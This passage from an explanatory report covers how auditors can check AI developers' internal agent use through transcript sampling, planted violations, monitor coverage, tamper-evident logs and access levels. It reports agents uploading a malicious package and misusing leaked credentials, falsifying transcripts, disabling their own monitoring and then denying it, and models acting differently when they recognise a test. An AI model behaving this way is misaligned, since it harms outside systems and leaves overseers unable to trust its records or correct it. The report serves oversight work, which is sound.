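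For rare violations, the correction is nearly useless. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items break a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all reported violations false. In the original month, with 100 violations in 10 million sessions, the same rate would produce about 10,000 false reports. Subtracting them would require an extremely precise estimate of f. If people checked the AI's verdicts on 3,000 clean sessions and found no false reports, f could still be as high as 0.1%, which would again mean about 10,000 false reports. A better method is to have people check every violation the AI reports among the unflagged sessions. This removes the false reports and leaves the question of how many violations the AI missed.

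### Planting violations

The auditor can measure those misses by writing transcripts that contain known violations, mixing them with real transcripts, and counting how many violations the AI catches. If it catches 80 of 100, its sensitivity is probably between 71% and 87%. To show at 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 95%, the auditor would need it to catch 59 out of 59.

An AI reviewer can also read all 9,990,000 unflagged sessions, which no team of people could do. Suppose it has only a 50% chance of catching each violation, independently of the others, and people check everything it reports and confirm no violations. The limit on missed violations then falls from about 10,000 to four.

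But the misses are probably not independent, since an AI may miss every violation of a particular type. Some of Anthropic's monitors look for sabotage and reckless behaviour in a model's written reasoning. In a later test, they would have missed the most serious of the four incidents because the model's reasoning led them to classify the model's environment as simulated. Running the same monitor again probably wouldn't catch much of what it missed the first time.

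Planted transcripts have a similar weakness, since they contain only violations somebody thought of. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says such tests are informative only if the planted attacks resemble real ones. The auditor therefore still needs people to read a random sample of unflagged sessions, because they might notice a type of violation nobody anticipated.

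### How much developers review

In April 2026, Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on how it monitors internal use of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Two AI monitors review the activity of most internal users after the fact. One reads only the model's output, including its reasoning, while the other also reads the prompts:

| Internal activity | Output-only monitor | Monitor that also reads prompts |
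| --- | --- | --- |
| Most common agent software | All output with extended reasoning | 25% of steps in which the agent acts |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of output with extended reasoning | 0.2% |
| All traffic | No general sample | A further 0.02% |
| Reinforcement learning and most evaluations | Not covered | Not covered |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. Its 25% share of actions reaches more than 25% of sessions, because agents usually take many actions in each. If it selects each action independently, it has about a 94% chance of selecting at least one in a session of ten. The 0.2% share gives much weaker coverage. Anthropic has separate monitors for reinforcement learning, and it logs all those runs and most evaluations, so an auditor could still sample them afterwards.

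Researchers read only about 50 runs a week in total, a tiny part of this activity, after further automated filters remove 95% of what the second monitor flags. These are the runs that looked most suspicious, so even if all of them were clean, an auditor could not use them to put an upper limit on the overall violation rate.

Anthropic also planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in one day's traffic, and the later filters passed four of them on for human attention. This is the right kind of test, but with only five transcripts, the true share the filters would pass on could be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

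After the July incidents, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that evaluations, particularly those run by third parties, had been a gap. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. By the end of August, it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

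GovAI knew of only two companies that had published information about this kind of monitoring, Anthropic and OpenAI, and concluded that outsiders could not judge how effective the monitoring was overall at either. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objected that this reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

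GovAI wants companies to publish what share of output they monitor for each type of use, how many planted transcripts reach human reviewers, and how many of those the reviewers escalate. An auditor could use the coverage figures to divide sessions into risk groups and the planted-transcript results to calculate the sensitivity of the whole process. For example, if the monitor catches 80% of violations, later filters keep 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 90% of the violations they see, the process catches about 58%. If only a quarter of sessions are covered, it catches about 14%.

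### When one event matters more than the rate

A rate is most useful when violations are fairly common and none is disastrous. It can show whether new training has reduced credential misuse, or whether one team's agents behave worse than another's. Pinterest uses its daily estimates this way and alerts staff if a rate changes by more than a set amount in a week.

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs among about 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. That rate doesn't measure how serious the incidents were. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.

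A random sample would have needed about 167 million transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven runs. Anthropic instead searched all 481 million for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This filter was sensible because an agent that attacks a system over the internet will usually leave an address in its transcript. The filter would be much less useful for finding an agent that misused an engineer's key inside the company's own network.

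Serious incidents also need closer study than a sampled transcript normally gets. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later reran the models from various points in the transcripts, sometimes changing the evidence they saw, and concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased and its behaviour reckless. Under its agreement to investigate the four incidents, METR has eight weeks, with an option to extend.

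An auditor should therefore decide before sampling which violations would be serious enough to matter individually, such as breaking into another company's systems. The report should describe each one found, however low the overall violation rate is.

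## How can an auditor tell that records are complete and genuine?

Every sampling plan starts from a list of sessions that the developer supplies. To find missing sessions or false transcripts, the auditor has to compare the developer's list and transcripts with another source, preferably a record that neither the developer's managers nor its agents could have changed.

### Two directions of testing

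PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, distinguishes a company's claim that its recorded transactions happened (occurrence) from its claim that its accounts include every transaction they should (completeness). Auditors test occurrence by starting from a record and looking for the event. For example, they pick a transcript in which an agent changed a database and check that the database changed. They test completeness in the opposite direction, starting from an event and looking for the record, so they pick a change from the database's own log and look for the transcript of the agent that made it. The investigators at OpenAI were testing completeness when they drew messages from the agents' board and searched for their authors.

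An auditor who samples 299 transcripts and confirms every action in them has good evidence that the transcripts are genuine. But even a larger sample would provide no evidence about sessions that left no transcript.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that an audit method that is never wrong can't return "compliant" from the developer's logs alone. It compares two hypothetical months. In the first, every session obeyed the rule. The second is the same except for one extra session, in which an agent stole a key and nothing recorded it. The logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the logs must reach the same conclusion about both months, and "compliant" would be wrong for the second.

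The proof applies to a method that never makes a mistake, but an auditor giving reasonable assurance only has to show that omissions are unlikely. The PCAOB lets auditors who use a company's data test either the data's completeness or the controls over it. At an AI developer, the auditor could start 299 test sessions, spread at random over the usual ways of launching an agent, and look for the transcripts afterwards. If all 299 turn up, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of sessions launched in those ways go unrecorded. The test can't cover a launch tool that the auditor was never told about, just as nobody could review the FBI's filter searches before NSD learned that the filter existed.

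### Matching transcripts with other records

Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. A person must approve each email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The agent keeps a log, a separate server records the approvals, and every outgoing email passes through a mail gateway with its own log. In one scenario, the agent's log contains three emails and passes every technical check, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account.

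Matching the two logs shows the gap but not its cause. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its normal path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. Zhao seems right to leave the verdict on that email open until another record shows who sent it.

Shared accounts are an even bigger problem when the violation is credential theft. If an agent uses an engineer's key, the database logs the engineer's name, and an auditor who compares names will see nothing odd. The auditor needs a log that also identifies the machine behind each request. A computer can then find every request that used an engineer's key but came from a machine running agents, and look for the matching transcripts. This check can cover the whole month without sampling, but it will miss any agent that never used a system with its own log.

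Records of computing time cover more activity, because every model needs chips to run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which the computing power used by all declared jobs must add up to the total capacity of the data centres. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how companies allocate their computing power, which would make this comparison possible.

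Accounting for computing time is imprecise because chips also sit idle and jobs fail halfway. Suppose the auditor can account for 99% of the computing time spent on agents, and the remaining 1% could contain 100,000 average sessions. The auditor could then detect a research team that ran half a million sessions without logging them, but not 100 deleted sessions, which would use about 0.001% of the total.

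A developer that rents chips gets bills from a cloud company, and these can provide another count. The auditor should ask the cloud company for them directly. The PCAOB treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than internal evidence, which would include charges between the developer's own departments. If an audited company passes on an outsider's electronic records, the auditor must consider whether the company changed them. Even a genuine bill shows how much computing the developer bought but not what its agents did with it.

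Network records are more detailed. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends sending any network traffic that agents need through a monitored gateway. The gateway is meant to control the agents, but its log would also give an auditor a list of events to match with transcripts. The log would be most useful if a team that doesn't run the agents kept it and the agents couldn't bypass the gateway.

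All these comparisons depend on knowing where the computers are. Like the inspectors who accounted for Iraq's declared nuclear material, an auditor could match every record from the known data centres and learn nothing about an undeclared one.

### Asking the staff

Employees may know about a system that appears in no log, so interviewing them is a good way to find out where to look, though a poor way to prove that records are complete. An auditor could ask engineers how they would run a model without leaving a transcript, a question they can answer without accusing anyone, and then test whether each route works.

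The interviews should be private, and the auditor should choose who to talk to. Whistleblowers should be able to report to the auditor as well as to the company, since a company that receives all the tips also controls the record of them. A specific tip can justify a search, but a lack of tips is weak evidence that the records are complete, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute that partly concerned their contacts with outsiders.

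Whistleblowers also choose their own subjects and timing. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and went public. His main complaint was about the culture of AI companies. That may well matter more than a missing log, but an auditor can't tell from it which transcripts to request.

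### Running a job again

Accountants sometimes repeat a procedure that the company's staff carried out, to see whether they get the same result. An auditor of an AI developer can give the same model the same input and compare the output with the record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning parts of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that the job took place.

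*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system for verifying individual answers. The operator signs a receipt that identifies the exact input and output. If somebody challenges the answer, independent verifiers run the model again and compare the outputs. The system ties each job to one type of chip and specifies the software versions, because small differences in calculation can change a model's output.

An agent's session is harder to rerun than a single answer because it depends on web pages, databases and other agents that may have changed since. The auditor can replay the model's side of the session by giving the model the results these sources returned, as recorded in the transcript. This checks whether the model would have written the words attributed to it, but not whether the recorded results are genuine. The auditor also needs access to the model, which the investigators at OpenAI didn't have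 for most of the agents in the attack.

Rerunning a declared job tests whether its record is genuine, but it can't reveal undeclared jobs.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log makes changes to its records detectable but doesn't prevent them. The idea is older than AI agents, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's method for time-stamping documents, which Schneier and Kelsey adapted to protect logs on computers that an attacker might take over.

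An auditor can start with a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even a comma gives a completely different hash. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. An auditor who holds only a transcript's hash can't read the transcript, but can later check whether a transcript the developer produces is the original.

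The software can then chain the records together by including the previous hash in each new calculation. In a simplified form of the formula in *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling and logging agents' actions, the hash of record i is:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ∥ r_i)

Here H is the hash function, r_i is the record, and ∥ means joining the two pieces of data. If somebody changes record 5, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

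A chain is slow to check if the auditor wants only one record out of millions. A Merkle tree solves this. The software hashes every transcript, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. For 10 million transcripts this takes 24 rounds. To prove that one transcript belongs to the tree, the developer gives the auditor the transcript and 24 other hashes, and the auditor recalculates the path to the root. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 768 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a somewhat different structure by Crosby and Wallach that needs about 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

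The developer then has to commit to the root by publishing it or giving it to an outsider who records the time. Otherwise, the developer could change a transcript, recalculate all the hashes and present a new log that passes every check.

Finally, the auditor picks random positions in the tree, and the developer must produce the transcripts at those positions with their proofs. As with any random sample, the auditor should choose the positions only after the developer has committed.

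### Deleting the 100 violations

Suppose the developer in the running example publishes a month-end root covering all 10 million transcripts. A manager then learns about the 100 thefts and deletes those transcripts. The developer can no longer produce matching transcripts for 100 positions in the tree. The auditor can't tell what the missing transcripts contained, but knows how many are missing and where they belonged.

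The auditor should have a computer check all 10 million positions for the gap, which doesn't require anyone to read the transcripts. A random check of 299 positions would have only a 0.3% chance of hitting a deleted transcript.

If the manager deletes the transcripts before the developer publishes the root, the tree contains 9,999,900 transcripts. Every one matches its hash, the developer can answer every challenge, and an auditor who reads them all finds no violations. The commitment is genuine, but the log it covers is incomplete. The commitment is just as ineffective if the manager keeps all 10 million transcripts but rewrites 100 of them before publication.

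| What happens to the 100 transcripts | Check against the published root | Comparison with an independent count of sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted after the commitment | 100 missing | 100 missing |
| Deleted before the commitment | No problem found | 100 missing |
| Rewritten before the commitment | No problem found | No problem found |

To catch the rewritten transcripts, the auditor would need a separate record of what the agents did, such as the database's log of which machines used the engineer's key.

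The independent count in the table has to be exact. One way to get an exact count is to number documents in advance, an old accounting control. A system outside the agent team's control could issue each session a number before it gets any computing time, so a deleted transcript would leave a gap in the sequence. A session that started without a number would still go undetected.

Frequent commitments also help. A manager who hears about the theft the next day may still have weeks to delete the transcript undetected if the root is monthly, but is too late if it is hourly. This is probably the greatest practical benefit of a tamper-evident log, because people often don't learn that a record is damaging until some time after they make it. Frequent commitments do much less against an agent that falsifies its transcript during the session.

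Designers of these systems differ in how clearly they state the limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which built and measured a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it can't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify both completeness and integrity without trusting the operator. That can be true for calls that pass through its checkpoint, but not for actions that bypass it.

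Certificate Transparency, the most successful log of this kind, records the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine, and it now covers billions of them. Major browsers reject a certificate without proof that a log has accepted it, so a certificate left out of the logs is nearly useless. An AI developer could similarly have its databases refuse any agent that can't prove its session is being recorded. An agent with an engineer's key might still pass as the engineer, unless the database also checked which machine the request came from.

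### Copies that the developer cannot change

Someone outside the developer's control should hold at least the hashes, and preferably copies of the transcripts. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator runs its own append-only log (one that allows additions but no changes), everyone still has to trust the operator.

Zhao reports an experiment that tested two ways of recording an agent's work against 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log that the agent's own software kept about itself detected none, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. The test was small and used planted faults, but the difference is what the theory predicts.

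A custodian must receive the records automatically, as the agent works. If the developer's staff choose what to send, or can hold it back for a week, they can remove or alter records before the custodian receives them. The contract matters as much as the technology, because a cloud company will normally delete its customer's data on request. That makes it a poor custodian unless the developer gives up the right to have records deleted.

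Full transcripts may also contain trade secrets and personal data, and holding them elsewhere gives thieves another target. The developer could encrypt them and release single sessions when the auditor asks, as *Agent Flight Recorder* does with its events. The custodian could then stop the developer from deleting a transcript but not from losing its key, so an auditor should treat a transcript that nobody can decrypt as missing.

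### Checking how developers use their chips

Research on verifying AI computing use has mostly aimed to help countries check that none of them is secretly training a large model, rather than to help auditors check a developer's records. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that each snapshot came from a declared training run. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

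If a secret training run used 1% of a developer's chips and left a snapshot of the model on each of them, inspecting 299 random chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one snapshot. This method works for training because training changes the model, but a snapshot would not show whether an agent had stolen a key, since the model is the same either way.

Work in 2025 added several ways to check for undeclared jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a registry of jobs alongside compute accounting and reruns. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes special hardware that would issue receipts for the jobs it runs, which a company could combine into a statement about everything its chips did in a month. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines a system of network taps (devices that copy traffic from a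 cable) that would log random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips. It warns that encryption could make the samples unreadable, that data might leave by other routes, and that tapping individual chips would be very difficult.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the most detailed design for a tap around a whole data centre. A device hashes everything that enters or leaves, and the auditor receives only the hashes. Later, the auditor picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer must send the original data behind them to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the auditor. Each side can observe the parts of the device it worries about, so the two sides don't need a processor they both trust.

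The tap's main advantage for an audit is that it makes the first record, instead of the developer's logging software, so the developer cannot delete traffic before the commitment. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting if 0.1% of records were false, regardless of the amount of traffic. If only 0.001% were false, as in the running example, the chance would be about 3%.

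The design aims to stop a company from secretly getting the results of hidden work out of the data centre. It isn't meant to detect the work itself, and it doesn't address undeclared data centres. If an agent used a stolen key on a database in the same building, nothing would cross the tap. The design also relies on a later stage that reruns jobs exactly, which the paper acknowledges is difficult.

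Engineers have built hash chains, Merkle trees, public logs and tamper-evident recorders for agents. The data-centre tap, Shavit's chip inspections and the special hardware are still proposals, although the tap's designers expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that their two highest levels of assurance were not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. Only the highest level would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

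### Protecting the logs from the agents

Most of these methods assume that the company might tamper with its records. METR argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) that AI agents might do so too. METR thinks current agents are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from people, and recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. But those records can't be relied on if an agent can alter them or stop the system from making them. METR therefore wants developers to treat everything an agent produces as untrusted, and to treat the tools that record and display it as critical security infrastructure.

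There is already good evidence that AI agents can make records unreliable. In the July 2026 incident, agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed two further cases in which agents had weakened its internal monitoring, and that one of the agents then falsely denied it. The PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but it requires extra work if there are signs that a document may not be authentic. By that standard, an auditor of AI agents should now always do the extra work.

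Many companies treat logging as a convenience for engineers, who want to read and adjust it easily. If they treated it as a security system, AI agents would have no permission to change it, few people would, and an alarm would go off when records stopped arriving. Companies would also invite outsiders to attack the system. METR has tested parts of the internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, and each test found new vulnerabilities. The auditor should also be able to read the stored data directly, in case the tool that displays it is faulty.

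This would slow engineers down somewhat, which matters at a company where agents write most of the code. The delay seems justified for agents with access to important systems, but less clearly so for every small experiment.

US agencies have begun to take a similar approach. NIST, NSA and CISA include securing monitors and retaining evidence among their ten practices, and they tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses. NIST also plans to examine how its guidance on logs and forensic evidence should change for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The practices are voluntary, and the new log guidance doesn't exist yet.

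A developer needs an outside custodian for its logs even if it improves its own security. Its security team can keep agents away from the logs, but the team's managers could still order it to delete them.

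## How much access should auditors have, and what do developers object to?

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being audited and on how far the auditor is willing to trust the developer. An auditor who has a few weeks with a model and some internal documents can find careless mistakes. To rule out deliberate concealment, the auditor would need continuous access to logs, hardware and staff, which no auditor has yet had. Developers object that deep access would expose their trade secrets, security weaknesses and customers' data. Most of these objections have workable remedies, but several of the remedies would also let the developer watch or steer the auditor.

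### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an audit can rule out. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level before.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | Can detect | Cannot rule out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to versions of one system, its written reasoning, company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
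| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, computing records, past incidents, interviews across teams | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in unsampled areas; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All model internals, detailed logs, internal safety messages, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major hidden training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
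| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden jobs | Entirely new evasion techniques |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, and thought the two higher levels might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. METR's current access at Anthropic fits AAL-2 best. METR meets AAL-3's requirement to take no money from the company, but it can't examine whatever it likes.

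The difference between AAL-2 and AAL-3 matters most for an audit of internal deployment. At AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. In the running example, this auditor could support the 1% claim with 299 clean transcripts, but would have to trust the developer's list of sessions. At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any part of the company, so it could compare the list with other records.

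Even AAL-4 might miss a few violations. The concealment that Brundage and colleagues worry about is mostly of hidden training runs and systems, which use far more computing power than a hundred deleted agent sessions.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to assume that anything a company withholds without a good reason is unfavourable. This rule would remove much of the benefit of withholding a damaging record, provided the auditor knew the record existed.

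### Seeing inside the model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. At AL1 ("black-box" access), evaluators can send the model inputs and read its outputs, but they learn little else. At AL2 ("grey-box"), they see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and get substantial information about its training and safeguards. At AL3 ("white-box"), they can see everything inside the model and retrain it. The time evaluators have also affects what they can do. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas evaluators with more than 20 working days can design their own tests and repeat them.

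Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests are becoming unreliable because models often recognise a test and may behave better during it. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the company's o3 model. Its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed its remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks.

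Reading the model's reasoning doesn't always reveal that it recognizes a test. Anthropic looked for test awareness inside its model Mythos Preview and found it in 6.5% of cases where the model didn't mention it, while the model mentioned it in 0.8% of cases. Outsiders with black-box access can't do either experiment. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have at least the model's raw written reasoning, its internal activity, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to fine-tune it. It also proposes that outsiders should get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

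Apollo has an interest in this argument because it performs such evaluations, but Anthropic's results support it. The argument applies mainly to tests. A compliance auditor studies work that agents have already done, and doesn't need to look inside the model to show from a database's log that an agent used an engineer's key. The auditor may need access to the model's internals to find out whether the agent understood that it was breaking a rule. Parity is also not enough if a research team keeps its agents' logs from the company's own safety staff, because the auditor won't see them either.

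### Checking a company against its own promises

By May 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage the most serious risks from their models. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) discusses how an outsider could check whether a company follows its framework. Such a review does not assess whether the framework is good enough, so a company could pass by following a weak one.

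They sort the evidence into four tiers:

- **Structural:** organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements by management
- **Procedural:** internal reports, process documents and approval emails
- **Operational:** staff interviews, meetings and internal messages
- **Technical:** system logs, monitoring tools and the models themselves

A reviewer who sees only structural evidence can confirm that the company has a safety officer, but not that anyone listens to the officer. In the "minimalist" review that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm examines only this tier of evidence, and the company announces only that a review took place. It would show almost nothing about what AI agents did. The comprehensive version covers all four tiers and includes a published summary.

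Some promises are too vague to audit. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. The company can't break that promise, even if it never consults anyone. They suggest naming the conditions under which it must consult someone. A company can also turn a broad promise into specific controls. If it promises to keep its safety argument for a model accurate after release, for example, the controls could include having two named people monitor the argument and reviewing the threats every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls. This makes the audit easier, but there is a risk that the company passes every test even though its controls are bad, as with Facebook's assessments.

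### METR's proposals

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that AI companies log every incident in which an agent acts against its developer's or user's intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or review them closely. METR's report on four companies earlier that year had already documented 44 such incidents, The Decoder reports.

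The investigators would first work out what happened, including whether agents colluded, deceived people or would have gone further. They would then look for the cause, such as a training run that had rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the planned fixes would address it. METR says it would help to remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. That could be very expensive for a large model. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it also supports narrower early investigations that give the public the basic facts.

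On 14 October, METR published a broader proposal on the risk of losing control of AI. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or access limits. According to METR, the proposal covers a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. An audit of past conduct would overlap mainly with the part on internal incidents.

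Being open about limits on access is the easiest of these requests for developers to grant, and it is very useful to readers, who can discount a favourable report if they know the company refused every interview. Private interviews will probably be harder to get. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers, staff may want a written assurance of what they can say before they talk to an auditor.

### Which evidence answers which question

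An auditor who starts with a specific question may not need full access. The last column of the table below gives the lowest assurance level that would normally provide the evidence.

| Audit question | Evidence needed | Lowest level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the company have a rule on credentials, and who enforces it? | Written policy, organisation chart, a few interviews | AAL-1 |
| Did staff review each model before internal use? | Models and dates of first use, taken from computing or access records; dated reviews; interviews with the reviewers | AAL-2 for models the company lists, AAL-3 for all models |
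| Did at most 1% of sessions break the rule? | Full list of sessions; random transcripts that the auditor selects; reviewers of known sensitivity | AAL-2 if the auditor trusts the list, otherwise AAL-3 |
| Did any agent exceed its permissions? | All transcripts; a record of each agent's permissions; logs from the systems it could reach | AAL-3 |
| Why did the agents misbehave? | Complete transcripts, the model itself, searches of the training data, staff interviews | AAL-3 |
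| Did anyone delete or alter records? | Logs outside the company's control, an independent count of sessions, surprise inspections | AAL-4 |

Only the question about why agents misbehaved requires access to the model, since the others depend mostly on logs, lists and people. A developer could therefore keep its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) secret and still support most of a compliance audit. But the logs are sensitive too. Internal agents do a lot of AI research, so an auditor who reads their transcripts will learn some of the company's research methods.

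### Leaks to rivals

The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. Charnock and colleagues point out that people who review several companies may also carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to. Some of the information that companies most want to protect is relevant to judging a model's risk, so leaving it out would weaken the audit.

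One way to guard against leaks is to keep the material on the company's premises. Auditors can work on company laptops, read documents in a secure room and have an escort. Companies planning a merger similarly let a "clean team" see confidential information but keep the team out of decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest. Keeping material on the premises works well against leaks, but it gives the company some control over the audit. The company may be able to read any notes that auditors keep on its laptops. Homewood and colleagues suggest tracking which files an auditor opens. This would help to trace a leak but would also show the company what the auditor suspects.

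The companies have discussed having employees observe embedded teams at work, but few engineers would describe a hidden problem in front of an observer. For tests of a model, Brundage and colleagues instead want a secure environment in which the company can't watch what the auditor tries. As a possible compromise, an outside custodian could hold the record of the auditor's activity and release it only if there is evidence of a leak.

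Another measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is a reasonable rule for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would force METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public would lose an auditor that could compare the two.

Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. These would reduce leaks and favouritism but exclude many people who know how a frontier developer works. METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees advise on narrow technical points but not lead an audit.

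### Control over the report

Developers also want to remove secrets from what the auditor publishes. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, though Anthropic's position had apparently begun to change by 8 October.

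Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and conclusions. But it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. A company may reasonably fear that a new evaluator will publish a secret by mistake, but an evaluator who hopes to earn more freedom later also has a strong reason not to start with a harsh report.

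The best remedy so far is the arrangement Anthropic has accepted for METR, which limits the company's redactions to a short list of categories and gives the auditor the right to dispute a redaction in public. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions, though people could disagree about which redactions are major. The two researchers who tested its monitoring that summer had no right to disclose this independently, so either the practice had changed or it was less standard than OpenAI suggested.

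Readers can learn from a public complaint about a redaction that something is missing, but they still can't judge whether it matters. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for such disputes. Arbitration would help more, provided the arbitrator could read the redacted text and the company had no say in choosing the arbitrator.

### Security and customers' data

Attackers may find it easier to steal a developer's secrets from an auditor than from the developer. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties, not only auditors, at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

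Attackers targeted METR twice in 2026. In March, they stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake, as METR (2026) disclosed. The attempt failed, and METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. It has since spent more on security. Its systems undergo security tests and audits at least once a year, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). It has a SOC 2 Type I certification, a common security credential, for which an assessor examined the design of its controls on one date but not whether they worked over several months.

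Encrypted hardware can protect both the developer's model and the evaluators' questions during a test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which evaluators ran unpublished test questions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside an encrypted environment, so they could protect their questions without needing a copy of the model. Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family, so the trial doesn't show that the method would work for a developer's largest models. An auditor might also use such an environment to search transcripts without reading them all, but would find only what they thought to search for.

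Customers' privacy is easier to protect. Withholding customer data from the auditor, as Anthropic does with METR, affects the audit mainly if internal agents handle customers' files, for example to investigate a complaint. Those sessions would then be missing from the population the auditor samples. The company could instead mask the personal details or let the auditor read those sessions only on site. If it excludes them, the auditor should report how many there were.

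### Cost, and the incentive not to look

An audit that costs a few million dollars a year is not a serious burden for a company seeking a trillion-dollar valuation. The staff time may matter more, since managers have to negotiate the terms, lawyers check documents, and engineers answer questions. Some of this money and time is needed however small the audit is, which makes the burden heavier for smaller developers.

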